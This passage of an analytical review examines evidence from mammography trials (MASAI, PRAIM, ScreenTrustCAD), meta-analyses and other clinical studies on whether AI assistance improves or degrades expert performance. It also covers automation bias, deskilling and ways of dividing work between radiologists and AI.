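The trial was designed to test whether AI-supported screening would increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit set as acceptable. The measured rate was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This rules out an increase above the limit, but it does not show that interval cancers fell. The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (P = 0.031), though the data also fit a true gain much smaller than the measured seven percentage points.

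AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading, but the published rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). In total, about 420 cancers were known in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Chance may explain part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably cancers that remain undiagnosed in the double-reading group and will be found at the next screening, much later or never.

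If women in the double-reading group also had about 420 cancers, double reading caught only 62% of them, and AI-supported screening improved on it by far more than seven points. This is the counting problem that Levman described for CAD. But some of the extra cancers found with AI may never have made the women ill, and finding those would have led only to needless treatment.

The types of cancer found are mixed evidence on whether the extra detection benefits women. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and nearly all of the increase was in tumours of 20 millimetres or less. AI-supported screening also found more of the aggressive triple-negative cancers (16 against 6) and no more low-grade DCIS. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Fewer advanced cancers at the next screening would be better evidence that women benefit.

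The trial tested triage, risk scores and outlines together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Hernström and colleagues intended the scores to make readers more hesitant to recall low-risk women and less likely to overlook a cancer in high-risk ones. This deliberately uses the tendency that causes automation bias. It could have made readers miss cancers with low scores, but the interval cancer results suggest that any such losses were small or were offset by gains elsewhere.

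The radiologists also often overruled the AI. They recalled only 38.9% of the women in the top-risk group, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Recalling all 655 women in this group would have added about 400 recalls, raising the total by more than a third.

The benefit seemed to grow during the trial. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the interim results for the first 80,033 women as 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Given the final totals, that leaves roughly 94 cancers with AI and 59 without among the remaining quarter of the women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to work with the system and came to trust it more. That is plausible, but the change is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

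### PRAIM: two readers, with or without AI

MASAI changed the number of readers and gave them AI at the same time. The German PRAIM study (Eisemann et al.) kept two readers for every woman, so it comes closer to measuring the effect of assistance itself. It included 461,818 women whom 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI group consisted of the 260,739 women for whom at least one reader used the AI software, and for more than half of them, only one reader did. The other group had 201,079 women.

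Vara tagged the least suspicious examinations, 57% of the total, as "normal" in the list of cases waiting for a reader. It also had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if a radiologist cleared an examination that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert showed her where to look and prompted her to confirm or change her decision.

After adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the other group, an increase of 17.6% (interval 5.7 to 30.8%). Recalls were 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. DCIS made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. Invasive cancers were 5.2 per 1,000 in the AI group and 4.8 in the other, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. The extra cancers were therefore less clearly important than those in MASAI. The published results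 do not include interval cancers.

The adjustment matters a great deal because radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tags before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations in the AI software and switched to their usual program for the others, partly because that program had better tools for difficult images and made it easier to discuss them with colleagues. The AI group therefore had a larger share of easy cases.

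Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each pair of readers was to use AI for an examination, depending on whether the software had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations where the pair was about equally likely to use AI or not. Pairs who almost always or almost never used AI counted for little, so the analysis mainly compared similar examinations read by the same people with and without AI.

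Without the adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers found and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, compared with 6.0 and 38.4 in the other group. The adjustment turned a 16% increase in recalls into a slight decrease and more than doubled the increase in cancers found. The adjustment may well be correct, since reader pairs differed and easy cases were indeed sorted. But radiologists might also have chosen their software according to how difficult an untagged examination looked, which the main adjustment would not have captured.

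The researchers got similar results with several other methods. They also ran a placebo comparison, in which the true effect should have been zero, and measured a difference of 0.8%. But the interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so they could have missed a sizeable bias. Some of the researchers worked for Vara's maker. PRAIM is useful evidence that the gains extend beyond a few Swedish clinics, but the randomised trial deserves more weight.

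The safety net shows more directly what the software contributed. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their decision after 1,077 of them. This led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, a far higher rate than for CAD's marks. Eisemann and colleagues say radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers. That is probably an overestimate, because the second reader might have caught some of them, and a reader who knew about the safety net might have searched less carefully before an alert appeared.

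Readers spent less time on examinations tagged as normal, with a median of 16 seconds against 30 seconds for examinations with neither a tag nor an alert. Some of this difference is expected because the tagged examinations were easier. The study could not measure reading times without AI, so it is unclear how much the tag itself shortened reading. In the AI group, readers still recalled 1,905 women whose examinations the software had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, about one in 95, had cancer.

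### ScreenTrustCAD: what "AI alone" meant

Neither MASAI nor PRAIM had a group in which AI read mammograms without a human reader. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports a study that came closer, ScreenTrustCAD. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI system from Lunit each read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three flagged a woman, two radiologists discussed her case, with access to the AI's scores and outlines, and decided whether to recall her.

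Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what would have happened if only some of the readers had taken part.

| Who read first | Women flagged for discussion | Women recalled | Recalled without cancer | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 1,379 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 1,295 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 615 | 246 |
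| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 1,447 | 269 |

One radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled slightly fewer women. The AI alone found nearly as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled 47% fewer women.

However, this study did not test full automation, because the AI worked alone only in the first reading. It could clear a woman by itself, but it could not recall one. If every woman it flagged had been recalled, the recall rate would have been 5.7%, almost twice the rate for two radiologists. Human discussion removed nearly four fifths of the AI's false alarms. A different threshold would have changed these numbers.

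The radiologists in the discussion also knew who had flagged each woman. When only the AI had done so, they knew that two colleagues had found nothing suspicious, and Dembrower and colleagues think this made them more likely to clear her. The AI may therefore not have been credited with some cancers it flagged, and the same tendency would have kept its recalls low. In a clinic where the AI was the only first reader, the discussion would not be influenced by two other radiologists' opinions, and it might lead to more recalls and more cancers found.

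Adding the AI to two radiologists found 19 more cancers and caused 68 more false alarms, or fewer than four false alarms per extra cancer. Adding the first radiologist to the AI found 15 more cancers and caused 680 more false alarms, or about 45 per extra cancer. The sceptical discussions probably lowered the AI's ratio, but the difference between the two ratios is large.

The AI found 19 cancers that both radiologists missed, and missed 23 that the radiologists found. Each therefore had useful information that the other lacked or did not use. As in CADET II, the totals leave out any cancer that every reader missed, so the study could not measure true sensitivity or specificity.

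### What happens to the middle-band claim?

The strong claim does not hold for the arrangements in MASAI and PRAIM, because on average readers with AI did better than readers without it. MASAI is the more reliable evidence because it was randomized. Its comparison was also demanding, since most women in the AI group had one reader while those in the control group had two. One reader without AI would presumably have caught fewer cancers than two, so the benefit of AI would have been larger in a comparison with a single unaided reader.

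PRAIM, which had two readers in both groups, supports the same conclusion. So does a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite. In that study, two readers with AI found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary mammograms, compared with 5.7 in a matched group from earlier years, and recalls rose from 6.2% to 6.6%. Historical comparisons are weaker evidence, but all three results would be hard to explain if AI assistance were generally harmful.

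These results are averages over particular ways of using AI. They are compatible with the experiments in which readers overlooked cancers that the AI had missed, because readers in the trials may have missed a few such cancers while finding a larger number that the AI had marked. The trials also do not show that every form of assistance would work, since both MASAI and PRAIM hid the AI's marks until the radiologist had examined the images herself.

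These trials do not settle the weak claim. MASAI did not measure how Transpara would have done without readers, so its assisted readers might have been better or worse than Transpara alone. ScreenTrustCAD measured the AI's first readings, but its radiologists did not see the AI's output until the discussion, so the trial had no assisted readers to compare with the AI. MASAI's readers cannot be used for that comparison because they used a different system and read different women's mammograms.

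Even the comparison ScreenTrustCAD did make has no clear winner. One radiologist with AI found more cancers than the AI alone, with humans discussing the cases it flagged, but also caused more than twice as many false alarms. Which is better depends on whether finding one more cancer justifies 45 more false alarms.

In PRAIM, radiologists kept their original decision after 1,156 safety-net alerts. Tracking how many of the women involved develop cancer over the next two or three years would show whether the radiologists were right to overrule the AI. If many do, assisted readers disregarded useful information, which would be evidence for the weak claim. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine these cases. Dembrower and colleagues plan a similar follow-up of women who were flagged by a reader or the AI and then cleared after discussion.

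### Could the history of CAD repeat itself?

Joann Elmore, who worked on the 2007 study of CAD, thinks it could. In a comment on an article by the physician Eric Topol, she wrote that CAD had also looked good in early studies and then disappointed in ordinary practice. She warned against applying MASAI's results directly to the United States, which differs from Sweden in its single reading, more frequent false alarms, and wide use of tomosynthesis, a form of three-dimensional mammography. She also pointed out that radiologists usually see the AI's report before they look at the images, which may change how they search.

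The trials address part of this warning. Unlike the early tests of CAD, MASAI and PRAIM measured what happened to women in working screening programmes. MASAI also counted interval cancers, so it could detect a rise in cancers missed at screening. It found no increase in false alarms like the one that followed CAD's introduction. PRAIM included clinics with equipment from five manufacturers and did not select radiologists by experience.

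But CAD also had a favourable trial in a working programme, CADET II, and still showed no benefit in American practice. MASAI is more convincing because its AI-supported readers found more cancers than double reading, while CADET II's readers with CAD only matched it. However, both trials used mostly experienced, high-volume readers. In MASAI, 16 radiologists read all the mammograms, and 11 of them read more than 5,000 a year. They recalled only about 2% of women, far below American rates. A system that helps these readers might have a different effect on someone who reads fewer mammograms and recalls one woman in ten.

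The timing of the marks is probably the most important difference. A clinic that buys the same software but displays the marks from the start is not using the method that succeeded in MASAI or PRAIM, and it may not get the same result. Its readers may be more likely to neglect areas the software has not marked.

According to Karolinska Institutet (2023), the hospital in the ScreenTrustCAD trial began using an AI-supported radiologist for screening in June 2023. That was three months before the study was published and before its planned follow-up of interval cancers. The decision had much better evidence behind it than the adoption of CAD did, but problems that take years to appear could still surface.

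Elmore helps to lead PRISM, an American trial that could address her concern more directly than the European studies. Single reading is the norm in the United States, so a trial there can test whether AI helps one reader without also replacing another.

England launched a larger trial, EDITH, in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, and The Citizen's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that it will run at 30 sites. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* says that researchers will assign women to groups at random. Zhang Jiawei's Xinhua report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026) says that recruitment started in Cambridgeshire. The trial's leaders hope to learn whether some mammograms need one radiologist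 instead of two. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

At least one radiologist will read every mammogram in EDITH, so the trial will not use full automation. Estimates from past examinations suggest that screening programmes could use AI to remove much of the human reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 tomosynthesis examinations in which AI triage would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

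## Does the same pattern appear in other expert work?

In most other kinds of work tested, the weak claim holds on average and the strong claim does not. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. The tasks ranged from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so nearly all resemble assisted review.

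Across the experiments' 370 comparisons, the human-AI pairs beat the humans alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the human or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). That shortfall supports the weak claim.

The strong claim requires human-AI pairs to do worse than both the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the pairs with the worse of those two in their supplement, and the pairs scored 1.14 standard deviations higher. Picking the worse performer after seeing the scores exaggerates this lead somewhat, but is very unlikely to explain all of it.

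An average can still include exceptions. In 315 of the comparisons, people made decisions and the researchers scored their accuracy. The human-AI pair did worse than the better partner in 175 of these. It did worse than the AI in 150 of the 175, and worse than only the human in the other 25. The pair therefore did worse than both partners in at most 150 cases, and probably in far fewer, but the published counts do not show how many.

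### When the machine is better than the person

The results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, the pairs beat the humans by 0.74 but fell 0.54 short of the AI. This was the case in the fake-review experiment, where the pair scored above the human but below the AI. When the human was better, the pairs beat both by roughly 0.4 or more. The researchers who ran the fake-review experiment also tested people on identifying birds. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, the humans alone 81%, and the pairs 90%.

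Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. A simpler possible explanation is that people mostly stick to their own judgment, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, so the pair's score stays fairly close to the human's. That works well when the human is better at the task than the machine, but badly when the machine is better. If this is right, the weak claim will become true of more jobs as machines improve, which Amin and colleagues' model also predicts.

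The results also depended on the type of task: the pairs did 0.27 worse than the better partner on decisions, but 0.19 better on tasks such as writing. The 0.19 gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably is not. Expert review consists of decisions, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure.

However, on tasks that involved images, the pairs did about as well as the better partner (0.07 better, with an interval from 0.22 worse to 0.36 better). They also did so when the AI was a deep learning system, the kind now used in breast screening. The largest shortfall, more than a full standard deviation, was in tasks with purely numerical data. These groups overlap and the researchers examined many of them, so no single comparison deserves much weight. But the overall average may overstate the shortfall for jobs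 like reading scans.

Margondai and colleagues object that most of these experiments predate today's language models and that many used simple classifiers. The shortfall was 0.56 in studies from 2020 and had disappeared in those from 2022 and 2023, which gave some reason for optimism. But it returned in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which shared almost no studies with the first. Removing eight outliers among its 54 experiments reduced the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20. The 2026 analysis also linked explanations from the AI to larger gains over humans alone, which the first had not. In both analyses, smaller experiments tended to report larger gains over humans alone, so the average benefit of assistance may be overstated.

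### Brain scans and written cases

*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) measured all the arrangements on the same kind of case. Before some brain scans, patients receive an injection of a contrast agent that makes certain tumours show up brightly. The study tested whether radiologists and an AI model could predict this brightening from scans taken without the injection. Eleven London radiologists each judged 100 cases, half of which had tumours that brightened, first alone and then, within the same week, with the model's prediction in view.

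The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Who decided | Balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.698 | 0.658 to 0.739 |
| Radiologist who saw the model's prediction | 0.743 | 0.711 to 0.775 |
| Model alone | 0.824 | 0.774 to 0.874 |
| Model with the radiologist's answer added | 0.841 | 0.791 to 0.891 |

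Seeing the model's prediction closed only about a third of the gap between the radiologists' performance and the model's. This supports the weak claim but counts against the strong one because the radiologists did better with the model than without it. Some of their gain may have come from seeing the same scans a second time, since they always read them unaided first.

Eight radiologists improved, one stayed the same and two got slightly worse. Those two probably also scored below the model, which would make them examples of the strong claim. But each judged only 100 cases, so their slight declines could easily be due to chance.

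The last row of the table comes from a calculation, not from radiologists working with the model. Where the model was uncertain, Ruffle and colleagues used a formula to blend its output with the radiologists' existing answers and stated confidence. This raised specificity from 72.7% to 77.9% and lowered sensitivity from 92.0% to 91.0%.

The overall gain of 1.7 points is too small to be sure of. The model's published intervals also extend exactly five points either side of the estimate on every measure, which suggests they came from a rule of thumb rather than a calculation. If the gain is real, the radiologists' answers contained useful information that the model lacked, as in the chest X-ray experiment. The formula used that information, but the radiologists, who had the same two opinions, performed well below the model.

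The task was also unusual. Radiologists normally look at the scan with contrast rather than guess what it would show, so the model's lead may be larger here than in their everyday work.

Physicians using a language model have shown a similar pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians written cases to diagnose and randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The rest used only the usual sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

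This again supports the weak claim but not the strong one. The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the researchers wrote its instructions carefully, while the physicians received no training in how to prompt it. Someone had also examined each patient beforehand and recorded the relevant facts. Gathering those facts is a large part of a physician's job in a clinic, and a model that scores well on written cases might do much worse if it had to decide what to ask.

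### Can a better machine make people worse?

In these studies, people fell short because they relied too little on a good machine. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, 2022) found the opposite problem in an experiment with 181 professional recruiters hired to assess 44 résumés. Dell'Acqua gave some of the recruiters AI recommendations and randomly varied their quality. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They also spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to accept the AI's choice automatically.

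A better AI makes fewer errors, but the person using it may catch a smaller share of them. For these recruiters the second effect was larger, so they did worse with the better AI. The readers who overlooked cancers that the AI had left unmarked may have had the same problem, but the mammography experiments did not vary the AI's overall quality in this way.

Dell'Acqua's result matters here because a middle band of ability can exist only if assisted performance falls at some point as the machine improves. But the result does not establish that the band exists, because it compares two groups who both had AI. Recruiters can do worse with a good AI than with a mediocre one and still do at least as well as they would alone. The recruiters were also doing a short paid task, and someone who has to work with the people she selects may have more reason to read carefully.

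### What growing agreement means

Experiments that last an hour or a week cannot show how people behave after years of using the same AI tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 chest scans from an American hospital system that introduced AI between 2019 and 2022. Doctors had ordered the scans because they suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. When the AI detects a clot, it shows the radiologist an orange alert and highlights the suspicious area.

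In the first year, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings. The rate fell to 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off. When the AI found no clot, they disagreed 2 to 3% of the time throughout.

The radiologists may have learned that the alerts were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Both would raise their agreement with the AI. Suppose the AI raises 100 alerts and 85 are correct. At first a radiologist rejects 30 of them, including all 15 false ones, so she misses 15 clots. Later she rejects only 12, so her agreement with the AI rises from 70% to 88%. If she has learned which alerts to trust, all 12 may be false, in which case she misses no clots and accepts three false alerts. If she has just become more willing to go along with the AI, perhaps only six of the 12 are false. She then misses six clots and accepts nine false alerts,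 so she makes 15 errors, as many as when she started.

Telling these apart requires an independent check on who was right, which the study did not have. The diagnosis rate helps little. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so the drop in rejections should have added nearly two diagnoses per 100 scans if nothing else changed. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues saw no such rise, but the monthly rate varied between 7% and 14%, enough to hide it. Five of the eight hospitals also began using the AI later than the others, so the second-year average may partly reflect different hospitals.

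Some patients had another scan within 30 days, which gives a partial check on the first reading. Where the radiologist had rejected the AI's finding, radiologist and AI agreed on the second scan that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Some of the rejections may therefore have been mistakes. But these percentages come from a few dozen patients at most, and a clot can form or dissolve between scans.

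The software also recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the image behind an alert. The quarter of radiologists who did this least (for 8% of alerts) and the quarter who did it most (for 45%) both agreed with 81% of the AI's positive findings. Radiologists in between (26%) agreed with 91%. A radiologist may disagree with the AI because she ignores it or because she examines its evidence closely, so a hospital that tracked only agreement could not tell which radiologists were being careful.

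Each radiologist read nearly twice as many of these scans per month, up from 5.3 to 10.4. The AI may have made them more productive, but the hospitals were also ordering far more scans. The number of radiologists signing them also differed, with 187 after the AI arrived and 309 over the longer period before. The average time from ordering a scan to a diagnosis stayed at a little over three and a half hours. Most of that is probably waiting, so it is a poor measure of how long anyone spent looking at the images.

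Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that mortality did not change. Deaths within a year support this (11.7% before and 11.8% after), but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1% of patients, more than chance would normally produce. The AI may not have caused this rise, because the later patients were slightly older, a much larger share of their scans came from emergency departments, and the period included the COVID-19 pandemic. Without an adjustment for such differences, the figures cannot show whether the AI caused harm.

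The researchers plan to use the staggered introduction of the AI to estimate its effects on diagnosis and health. So far, the study supports neither the weak claim nor the strong one, because it did not measure how accurate the radiologists or the AI would have been alone.

### Do experts lose the ability to work alone?

The best-known evidence that experts get worse at working without a machine is the colonoscopy study that Margondai and colleagues reviewed. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths, as part of a trial that switched it on or off depending on the day. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only examinations without AI, from the three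 months before its introduction and the three months after.

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Across 1,443 examinations, the share of patients with a detected adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The later group of patients was younger than the earlier one, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and 45% were men, up from 38%. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so the age difference would tend to lower the detection rate in the later group, while the higher share of men would tend to raise it. After adjusting for these differences, Budzyń and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower once the doctors had been working with AI. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was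 unknown for more than a third of the patients.

According to Margondai and colleagues, critics also noted that the study did not report how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel.

Their objection that two secondary measures did not fall significantly is only half convincing. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, almost the same proportion as the main result. This drop missed statistical significance (P = 0.071), probably because counts vary widely between patients. The result for advanced adenomas is harder to dismiss, since the average was 0.06 before and after. If the doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones seem to have been mainly the less dangerous kind.

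A more serious weakness is the lack of a comparison centre that didn't use AI. Other changes between autumn and winter, such as in staffing or the mix of patients, could have caused part of the decline.

Even if AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have searched less carefully because they had grown used to AI pointing things out, rather than lost their skill. Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and speculated that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. A letter to the journal by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel wall when they had AI. This habit might be easier to reverse than lost knowledge, but patients would be no better off until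 it was reversed.

In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may put that effort into other parts, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmful only if hospitals allow a decline in the skills doctors need to work without AI, and they recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately. This is reasonable, but the Polish study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

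In their reply to a letter by van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers described their work as generating a hypothesis and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Other evidence is mixed. Okumura and colleagues also studied AI-assisted colonoscopy, and an editorial on their work, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes the result as reassuring. The Polish researchers cite evidence that heavy automation weakened pilots' manual flying. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which pilots largely kept their manual skills but became worse at keeping track of the situation and working out what had failed.

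The Polish result also indicates roughly how much a loss of unaided skill could inflate the measured benefit of AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If using AI had already lowered those doctors' unaided detection by 6 points, only about 2 of the 8 points would be an improvement on their performance before AI, and the rest would offset that loss.

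## Which ways of dividing the work avoid the problem?

A machine's output can mislead a reader only if she sees it or relies on it. Clinics can therefore prevent some kinds of harm by changing what they show her and when, though each arrangement leaves other risks.

| Arrangement | What the expert sees | Harm it removes | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings on request | The machine's opinion of a spot she asks about | Distraction by false marks, and leaving the search to the machine | An unmarked spot can still reassure her wrongly |
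| Separate readings, combined afterwards | The images only | Any effect of the machine's findings on her reading | Whoever settles disagreements may misjudge the machine |
| Machine settles the clear cases | The images of the remaining cases | Any effect of the machine's findings on those cases | Nobody catches the machine's confident mistakes |
| A rule picks expert, machine or both | Depends on the case | Assistance where it usually does harm | The rule may choose badly |

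### Showing findings only where the reader asks

Ordinary prompts are meant to catch cancers the reader never looked at, but readers also look at cancers and mistakenly judge them harmless. Dutch researchers built a system for that second kind of error. The reader clicks on a spot that worries her, and if the software has marked it, she sees an outline and a suspicion score. All other marks stay hidden.

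In the first test, *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 mammograms with and without the system. Forty of the mammograms showed cancers that the original screening had missed. Average sensitivity, measured at false-alarm rates below 10%, rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, and reading time hardly changed. Most of the gain came from the non-radiologists, whose sensitivity rose from 25.2% to 39.2%. The radiologists' sensitivity rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, though one of the four got worse.

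The readers never opened about half of the software's false marks. On average, they overlooked only 5 of the 41 cancerous areas that the software had marked, meaning that they neither clicked on nor reported them. But they knew roughly how many of the cases were cancers, so they probably searched harder than they would in a clinic. Overlooked cancers may be more common in ordinary screening, and this system cannot help with those.

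A later study by Rianne Hupse and colleagues compared showing the software's findings on request with ordinary prompts. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 digital mammograms, 80 of them with cancer, once in each mode. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*, sensitivity was 91% (73 of 80 cancers) on request and 84% (67 of 80) with prompts. A single count for twelve readers is odd. The figures might be averages, or they might describe how many cancers the software could show in each mode, because ordinary prompts appeared only above a certain score. The article also reports that readers performed better with findings on request, while prompts made no major difference, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on those counts.

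The system gives the reader no reason to search less, because it never points out anything she has not already found. But she could still click on a real cancer, see no mark, and dismiss it for that reason.

### Combining separate readings

A clinic can record the reader's opinion without showing her the machine's, then use a formula to combine the two. The 2010 study tested this with a weighted average of each reader's suspicion score and the software's. For the radiologists, the formula gave a sensitivity of 32.7%, compared with 29.3% when they used the system themselves. The non-radiologists did better using the system themselves (39.2%, compared with 33.0% for the formula). The study had too few readers to settle which method is better, but the radiologists' result resembles that of the brain scan study, in which a formula combined the two opinions better than the radiologists did.

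A formula can also account for overlap between the two opinions, which an expert who treats them as independent does not. However, an expert must still read every case.

### Letting the machine settle the clear cases

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a way of dividing the work that saves reading time. The AI clears a woman if her score is below a low threshold and flags her if it is above a high one. A radiologist reads everything in between without seeing the AI's output. The study had 1.2 million German mammograms, most of which were used to develop the AI, but the figures below come from two screening sites that supplied no development data.

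| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI for clear cases, radiologist for the rest | 89.8% | 94.3% |

Among 10,000 women, 50 of them with cancer, the split arrangement would find about one more cancer than the radiologist alone and flag about 90 fewer healthy women. It would also reduce the radiologist's reading by 63%. The AI was worse than the radiologist overall but better on the cases it classified with high confidence, so dividing the cases between them worked better than either no automation or full automation.

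Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so detecting a cancer that both original readers missed could not improve the AI's results. Vara, which makes the system, paid for the study and employed several of the researchers.

The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident verdict. In PRAIM, which tested a similar Vara system, radiologists kept their original decision after more than half of the safety-net alerts. Radiologists who overrule a false alert improve on the simulated result, but those who overrule a correct one miss a cancer that the simulation counted as found.

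### Five pathways, with and without deference

In *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024), Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues used 149,105 screening examinations from the Australian state of Victoria. They compared five uses of an AI system called BRAIx with the state's usual practice, in which two readers review each examination and a third reviews it if they disagree. They counted interval cancers, so their sensitivity figures are lower than those of Leibig and colleagues.

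| Pathway | Sensitivity | Specificity | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 79.8% | 96.0% | – |
| AI alone | 75.0% | 96.0% | −100% |
| One reader advised by AI, before any effect of the advice | 67.3% | 95.6% | about −52% |
| AI replaces the second reader | 82.3% | 96.3% | −48% |
| AI settles the highest and lowest scores | 81.7% | 96.6% | −81% |
| AI sends most women to one reader and the rest to two | 77.2% | 95.7% | −46% |

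The researchers then simulated readers who sometimes switched to the AI's answer when they disagreed with it. In one version, readers switched only when the AI was right, in another only when it was wrong, and in a third regardless of who was right. The share of disagreements in which they switched ranged from zero to half.

A single reader improves if she gives way to the AI regardless of who is right, because this AI is better than the average radiologist and her results move towards the AI's. But if she gives way half the time when the AI is wrong and never when it is right, her sensitivity falls to about 62.6% and her specificity to 93.9%, which is worse than both the AI alone and an unaided reader, as the strong claim requires. This result assumes a reader who gives way only when the AI is wrong, and Frazer and colleagues did not observe anyone who behaves that way.

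Replacing the second reader with AI is safer, because only the third reader sees the AI's output. Sensitivity would fall below that of usual practice only if she deferred to the AI in about 30% of disagreements, whether she did so regardless of who was right or only when the AI was wrong. The pathway that sends most women to one reader depends much more on how readers respond to the AI. Its sensitivity ranges from about 73% when they follow the AI's mistakes to about 83% when they follow its corrections.

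MASAI's triage closely resembled that last pathway. In the simulation without any effect of advice, that pathway found 35 fewer cancers than usual practice, whereas MASAI found 76 more than double reading. The AI systems and screening programmes differed, but MASAI's readers also saw risk scores and outlines. The contrast is therefore some evidence, which MASAI alone could not provide, that the assistance itself helped them.

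### What a simulation leaves out

Both simulations reuse decisions that radiologists made under the old arrangement, but radiologists may read differently when they receive a different mix of cases. Suppose an AI clears 6,300 of 10,000 women and sends the rest to a radiologist, including nearly all of the 50 with cancer. About 1.3% of the women the radiologist sees then have cancer, instead of 0.5%. She might catch a larger share of the cancers because they are less rare, but she might also recall more healthy women, or tire faster without easy cases in between. If the AI also handles the most obvious cancers, the rate stays closer to 0.5%, but the remaining cancers are harder to see.

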